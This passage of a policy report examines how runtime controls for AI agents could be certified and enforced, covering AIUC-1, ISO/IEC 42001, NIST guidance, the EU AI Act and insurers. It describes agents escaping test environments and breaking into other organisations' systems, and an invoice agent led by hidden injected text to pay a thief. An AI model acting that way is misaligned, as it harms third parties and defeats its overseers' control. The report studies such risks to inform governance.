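The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs AIUC-1, gives a longer list of such changes in its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks. The list includes new data sources, new kinds of customer and newly discovered model abilities. AIUC prefers to retest only the affected parts, provided someone can show the rest is unaffected. This would save a lot of work, but it gives vendors a reason to describe changes as minor, as Boeing did with the 737.

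A certificate could deal with change by covering only an exact configuration. It would list the model version, prompt, tools, permissions and policy, and would stop applying if any of them changed. Software could do much of the checking. With every decision, Joshi and colleagues' prototype stores a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the policy. A customer could compare the hash in the agent's log with the one on the certificate. The log would need protection, because the prototype's log can't reveal tampering.

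The alternative is to certify the vendor's process for making changes. An assessor might check that the vendor repeats its attack tests before switching models and that somebody has authority to stop the release. Such a certificate can remain valid through many new versions of the agent. But it is only indirect evidence about the version a customer is using, and the vendor might follow the process carefully and still release an agent that is easy to fool.

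The two approaches suit different parts of the system. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing things that change slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would monitor settings and behaviour continuously. For the invoice agent, this could mean a yearly audit of the vendor, new attack tests for each model, and an automatic alert if the agent gains a tool that isn't on the certificate.

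### AIUC-1

AIUC launched its certificate in 2025 as part of a plan to insure AI agents. It told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make customers take specific precautions, much as the early fire insurers did. The certificate's standard covers six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society.

AIUC's submission includes an example similar to the invoice case, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The assessor would look at the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the limits on transactions and the records of past tool calls. A separate test would check whether the agent can be made to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its job.

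The July 2026 edition of AIUC-1 recommends that companies restrict agents to approved tools and validate the details of a call before it runs. Hooks that check each call against a policy, human approval for sensitive actions, and tamper-evident logs are all optional. A certificate alone is therefore not evidence that every payment passes through a control. The published requirements also set no maximum failure rate, so a buyer needs to see the test results as well as the certificate.

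Outside auditors examine the vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first auditor, and BSI offers the same kind of audit through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC requires a reassessment every year and technical tests at least every three months. This is frequent for a security certification, but a vendor could change its model the day after a test and not be tested again for nearly three months. The standard requires the vendor to decide which changes need internal approval, and gives a new model or a major change to the prompt as examples.

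The security specialist Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, raises concerns about independence. The vendor chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. The vendor also decides which agent to submit and which tools and data the assessment includes. The Cloud Security Alliance says that companies with several agents typically begin with the riskiest, but a vendor that wants an easy pass has reason to begin with the least risky.

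AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Its staff also help applicants find and fix gaps before the assessment, a process that usually takes four to eight weeks in all. Under FIPS 140-3, by contrast, a laboratory may not test a module it helped design.

AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused claims. That gives them a better incentive than most assessors have, but the incentive is weaker if other insurers carry most of the risk. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the certificate enabled "leading insurers" to cover ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents.

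AIUC acknowledges some of these limits. It disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and said that certificates should not replace a bank's own judgement. It also warned that reliance on a few assessors or test methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". If many banks relied on the same tests, they could all miss the same weakness.

The certificate is spreading anyway. KPMG lists the coding company Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey among the certificate's holders, and the Cloud Security Alliance includes certified companies in its public registry. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which writes the criteria for SOC 2, announced a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes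 it as a combination of the two existing assessments. BlackLine, whose software handles companies' financial operations, received AIUC-1 certification in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Assurance Levels

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the clearest example of certifying a process. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. The assessor examines documents and interviews staff but doesn't have to attack an agent. A company could pass because it identified the risk of fraudulent invoices, gave a manager responsibility for it and reviewed it every year, even if its account check didn't work.

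ISO/IEC 42001 has a more independent structure than AIUC-1, because the body that writes the standard does not accredit the assessors or issue the certificates. Sensiba, an audit firm, says the US accreditation body ANAB first accredited an assessor for the standard in September 2024. The certified organisation still chooses and pays its assessor. Zeltser advises buyers to check whether a vendor holds both certificates, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management around it.

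Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels for the companies that develop the most capable AI models, not for every business that uses an agent. Each level describes how confident the auditor can be in the conclusions. Two of the contributors work for AIUC and one works for UL Solutions, companies that could benefit from more auditing.

| Level | Length of audit | Rough cost | What the audit could miss |
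|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

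At level 1, a small team tests one system and mostly trusts the company's statements. At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Level 3 would give auditors access to everything, and somebody other than the audited company would have to pay them. Level 4 is meant to detect deliberate cheating and would include unannounced inspections.

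Auditors had carried out some level 1 pilots by January 2026. The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Assurance Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | A chosen agent and the controls around it | How an organisation manages AI | A leading AI developer's systems and, at higher levels, the whole company |
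| Who does the work | Accredited auditors and AIUC | An accredited certification body | One small team at level 1; several accredited auditors at level 3 |
| Who pays | The vendor | The organisation | Normally the developer, but not from level 3 upwards |
| How often | Tests every three months, audit every year | Yearly visits, full assessment every three years | From a single audit to continuous monitoring |

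A vendor of invoice software is unlikely to spend $300,000 on an audit, but it could copy the wording of the proposal's conclusions. The sample conclusion for level 1 gives the length of the evaluation, the auditors' access and the one ability they looked for. A certificate for the invoice agent might state that on a given date the assessor found no way to reach the bank without passing the account check, and that a named model resisted 2,990 of 3,000 malicious invoices. It would also list the changes after which neither finding applies.

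## Who could make agent standards binding

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union required an ordinary business agent to have a certified runtime control. The vendor of the invoice agent could pay for an assessment and publish the result, but a competitor could skip both without breaking any general rule. Several governments and companies could change this.

### What enforcement needs

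The research organisation RAND studied how American security rules get companies to comply. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven regimes, including PCI DSS, FedRAMP and the rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites and the electricity grid. They found that each needed four things:

- an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it
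- clear security requirements
- a way to verify that companies meet them
- penalties, or benefits that the organisation can take away

Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied. The researchers could not say which regimes produced the best security, because too little data on the companies' security was public.

Putting all four in place can take decades, as it did for the electric grid. After a 1965 power failure affected more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the industry responded with voluntary reliability measures. Congress made such standards mandatory only in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. A regime can also lose one of the four. The law behind the chemical-site standards expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce them.

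Standards for agent controls are at an early stage of becoming binding. The AARM specification lists the checks a product must have and comes with a review, but a vendor loses little by ignoring it. The European Commission can impose large fines on AI developers, but it has few specific requirements to enforce for runtime controls.

### Federal guidance and purchasing

NIST divided its agent programme into three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. It began by requesting comments on security, due by 9 March 2026, and on identity, due by 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST also planned listening sessions on what was holding back adoption, including in finance.

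Since then NIST has mostly published guidance and drafts. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* for giving agents a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Reliable identities would let a bank see which agent is requesting a payment and whom it works for. They would not stop the fraudulent invoice from being paid, because the agent requesting the payment is genuine.

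On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, with comments open until 18 December. The catalogue is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary, so that a laboratory and a vendor mean the same thing by "prompt injection", but it is not a test that a product can pass or fail.

NIST's planned control overlays could have more effect. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal systems, to one kind of system. Agencies already have to use that catalogue, and FedRAMP's original procedure draws its requirements from it. An overlay for agents could therefore reach cloud vendors through contracts they already have, without a new law.

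But NIST does not expect to finish the agent overlay, the last of five volumes, until 2027 (*Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, 2026). It planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026. In October the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only a January outline of one of them, on predictive AI, and listed the agent overlays as proposals. The new title follows an executive order of September 2026 that told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

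The most detailed federal advice on controlling agents came after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. Several amount to runtime controls. An agent should have only the access its task requires, its network traffic should go through a monitored gateway to approved addresses, and software should enforce the organisation's policy automatically. The agencies also tell developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

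These practices are voluntary (Johnson 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). They may also apply to companies that use agents, but they deal with agents that misbehave of their own accord. The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed, and they count hidden text from an attacker as an instruction. An unauthorised payment that the invoice agent decides to make without prompting could therefore be a control incident, but a payment it makes to a thief because of white text on a white background is not primarily one. The same gateway might block both payments, but a company that reported only control incidents could leave out the fraud.

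Contract terms would have more force than advice. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the US government's buying, drafted a clause for contractors whose language models handle government data. It revised the clause in June. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued the clause on 1 October without waiting for formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

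The June draft was mainly about data. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) lists the draft's subjects as data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development. GSA had already dropped its demand for the right to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and agreed to give written notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A duty to protect data might lead a contractor to restrict its agent's tools, but it does not require a check before every tool call.

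If GSA added such a requirement, it would resemble FIPS 140 more than CMMC, because a vendor could spread the cost over all its customers. RAND's researchers outline a scheme of this kind that would extend FedRAMP to authorise AI developers at three levels, based on how sensitive the work is. They rate its likely effect on security as medium, because it would reach only developers that want federal business, and strict terms could deter some of them.

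### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for AI systems in certain high-risk uses. The model rules apply to developers, and developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by testing models, restricting their sale, and fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

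The agents' break-ins are the first test of these powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. Both companies volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

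Formal investigations could follow in December or January. In Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission says only that it is studying the replies. Lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the Commission wins that argument, developers will have a strong reason to control agents during testing. A win would do much less about the invoice agent, because its vendor probably uses another company's model.

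The high-risk rules come closer to runtime controls. They require systems to keep automatic logs, let a human intervene or stop the system, and resist attempts to manipulate it. But they cover only listed uses, such as hiring and credit decisions. They would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that pays invoices, even though the invoice agent could quickly lose a company far more money.

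An amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026 also gave developers more time to prepare, postponing the duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, citing the lack of technical standards, which it had originally asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish by April 2025. Without these standards, a maker knows that a human must be able to oversee its system but not how an authority will judge whether the oversight is good enough. Most makers of systems for the listed uses will assess their own work, as under the Cyber Resilience Act.

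### American laws and early access to models

Three US states have passed laws regulating developers of the most advanced models. The table compares these laws with the European rules and a federal arrangement for examining models before release.

| Law or arrangement | Who must act | Main duties | Timing | Does it reach runtime controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Manage serious risks, report incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 | Only as one way to reduce risk |
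| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Makers and users of AI in listed areas | Logs, human oversight, resistance to attack | December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, within those areas |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 | Only if the developer's plan includes them |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 | Only if the developer's plan includes them |
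| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Only if the developer's plan includes them |
| US framework for early access | Developers of the most advanced models | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | Since June 2026; officially voluntary | No |

A safety framework is the developer's own plan for preventing serious harm. The state laws can penalise a developer that doesn't publish one, but they leave most of the content to the developer, much as Ohio's law does with security programmes. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026 that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits could show whether a developer follows its plan, but a buyer won't be able to learn from them whether another company's agent can send money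 to an unlisted account.

The federal arrangement has had more force than its voluntary status suggests. A June 2026 executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a national-security law publication, described the result as licensing in practice.

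The government can thus keep a model off the market faster than most courts could, much as a browser maker can stop trusting a certificate issuer. Browser makers publish their rules, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. By RAND's criteria, the framework has authority and a severe penalty but no clear public requirements, so developers can't know in advance what will satisfy it. It also applies to a model before release, when nobody has yet connected the model to a company's payment system.

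### Guidance in Singapore and China

In January 2026, Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for companies that use agents. It advises them to limit an agent's tools and permissions, decide which actions need human approval, and make named people responsible for the results. For the invoice agent, this would mean choosing the €5,000 approval limit deliberately and saying who answers for it. The framework is voluntary, like NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and could gain force the same way, if customers write it into contracts or courts use it to judge what was reasonable.

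China's advice has focused more on one product, OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the industry ministry had warned about insecure installations of it. The ministry told organisations to check whether outsiders could reach the agent over the internet, and to strengthen logins and access controls. In March, Bloomberg reported that China was restricting its use on office computers at state agencies and state-owned companies, including banks. A government that controls so many employers can enforce a rule about agents without certifying any, though such restrictions don't help a vendor show that its product is safe.

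### Platforms that could refuse agents

Browser makers enforced HTTPS by putting a warning between visitors and websites that didn't use it. Several companies are in a similar position between agents and what agents need.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply the models that other vendors' agents run on, and could stop serving a vendor whose agent lacked controls. But it would be hard for them to tell which agents lacked controls. A browser can detect whether a connection is encrypted, while a model provider can see that its model has asked to call a payment tool, but usually not whether the vendor's software checked the account number before sending the money. The provider would have to rely on the vendor's own claims, as Internet Explorer relied on the privacy codes that websites supplied, or require evidence such as signed receipts from the control.

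Model providers also compete for the agent vendors they would be disciplining. A vendor can often switch to another model, so a strict provider might lose revenue without making agents any safer. Browser makers faced less of this risk, because a website that disliked the warnings could not choose its visitors' browsers.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run marketplaces where businesses buy software for their clouds, and could list only agents that had passed an assessment. This would probably influence companies that prefer to buy through a marketplace, but vendors could still sell directly. Microsoft, which wrote one of the rival control specifications, could also require its own hooks in agents sold through its marketplace. That would spread the specification quickly but give competitors reason to suspect Microsoft's motives.

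Tool registries, the directories where agents' users find MCP servers, could refuse tools instead of agents. When the MCP project opened its public registry in September 2025, it checked that publishers controlled the names they used but left security scanning to others. A name check would stop a stranger from posing as a known payment company, but it would not have caught the unofficial Postmark server, which turned malicious only in a later version. A registry that required an assessment of every version would list far fewer servers, since developers have published tens of thousands and many are hobby projects. Chrome's gradual approach to HTTPS suggests that registries would do better to make basic checks cheap first, then label the tools that lack them, and block those tools only when few remain.

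The card networks may be in the strongest position, because they can refuse a payment and their member banks bear some of the cost of fraud. Mastercard and Visa have both begun to identify agents. Mastercard announced in April 2025 that agents would have to register and be verified before using its Agent Pay service. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced that October, approved agents sign their messages so that an online shop can tell them from other automated visitors. These programmes mainly establish who is paying and with whose permission. Visa or Mastercard could later make runtime controls a condition of registration and pass the cost of fraud to companies that lacked them, as they do with PCI DSS. But many invoices are paid by bank transfer, which the card networks' agent rules don't cover.

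### Buyers and insurers

A large customer can act without waiting for a platform. It can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor shows that every payment passes through a control, and it can require the vendor to pay if one bypasses it. The second condition is more useful than asking for a certificate because the vendor loses money when the control fails. Small customers rarely have the bargaining power to demand such terms, and large software vendors commonly cap their liability.

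The contract would also need to say which failures count. The vendor will reasonably refuse to pay if its control works but the customer's staff have put the thief's account on the approved list. But it should pay if, without telling the customer, it added a tool that could edit the list. A certificate that names the exact tools and permissions would help settle such disputes.

Insurers have started by limiting their own exposure to AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion makes agents riskier to use, but it applies equally to companies with good controls and those with none. It gives companies a reason to meet a standard only if the insurer will restore cover for those that do. AIUC's plan to insure certified agents works this way, and would appeal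 to buyers much more if ordinary policies routinely excluded agents.

Insurers will also need to learn which controls prevent claims. A company that loses €4,800 to a false invoice may never claim, or may record it as ordinary payment fraud without mentioning an agent. Unless insurers ask on claim forms whether an agent was involved, what it could access and whether a control checked the action, they could collect premiums for years without learning which controls to require.

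### The case for government

People who want governments to lead argue that a company that saves money on controls may not pay when its agent breaks into someone else's network. RAND's researchers found similar reasoning behind the rules for nuclear plants and chemical sites, where companies invest too little because the damage would fall mostly on outsiders. A law can also bind companies that aren't motivated by federal contracts or reputation. The researchers rated government-enforced standards highest of four approaches, both for security and for the likelihood that companies would comply.

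The main objection is cost, especially to small companies, and RAND gives the approach its worst rating on that point. CMMC shows that this objection can stop a programme even when its requirements are old and widely accepted. A legislature may also write the wrong details into law. A rule written in 2024 for chatbots would barely have covered tool calls, and a rule about today's eight or sixteen hooks could become outdated just as fast. Governments can partly avoid this by requiring a result, such as no payment to an unapproved account, and leaving the method open.

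RAND's ratings are its researchers' judgements of regimes that don't yet exist, and they cover the security of leading AI developers rather than every business that uses an agent. A law strict enough for a developer whose model could attack a power grid would be too strict for a shop whose agent answers emails.

### The case for industry

Supporters of industry leadership argue that the people who build agents know where the controls must go and can change a standard in weeks. They also expect companies to take rules more seriously if they helped write them. RAND's researchers accept that this sense of ownership could produce more meaningful compliance than a government programme. NIST's initiative rests on a similar belief, since its first aim is to help industry develop the standards. PCI DSS and the early grid rules show that an industry can organise itself without a law.

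Opponents reply that an industry group has to attract members to its scheme, so it can't require much of them. RAND rates industry-led certification medium-low for both security and compliance, since a company that stays out risks little except its reputation. The card networks could demand more because they controlled access to payments. Agent vendors have no comparable power over one another, and a faulty control often harms their customers more than it harms them.

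NIST's present approach is closer to RAND's fourth option, in which companies regulate themselves and the government helps with standards, information and testing. This option imposes the least burden, but the researchers rate it low on security and compliance because companies that don't cooperate can carry on as before.

### The case for open communities

Advocates of open specifications argue that nobody should have to buy one company's product to make an agent safe. A free specification lets a customer write a policy once and use it with several vendors' agents. Outsiders can read the text, find mistakes and test it in working software before others depend on it. The internet's engineers beat the official OSI committees this way. An open process also gives small companies and foreign developers a say they wouldn't have in a government ministry or a vendors' consortium.

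In practice, influence over an open specification can be unequal. Companies can pay staff to work on it full time, and a small group of large firms holds most of the power in the foundation that governs MCP. A community could adopt rules like the Internet Engineering Task Force's for choosing and removing its leaders, but these would not solve the larger problem of enforcement. Nobody has to use an open specification, as DNSSEC's low adoption shows, and those who do can leave out the hard parts.
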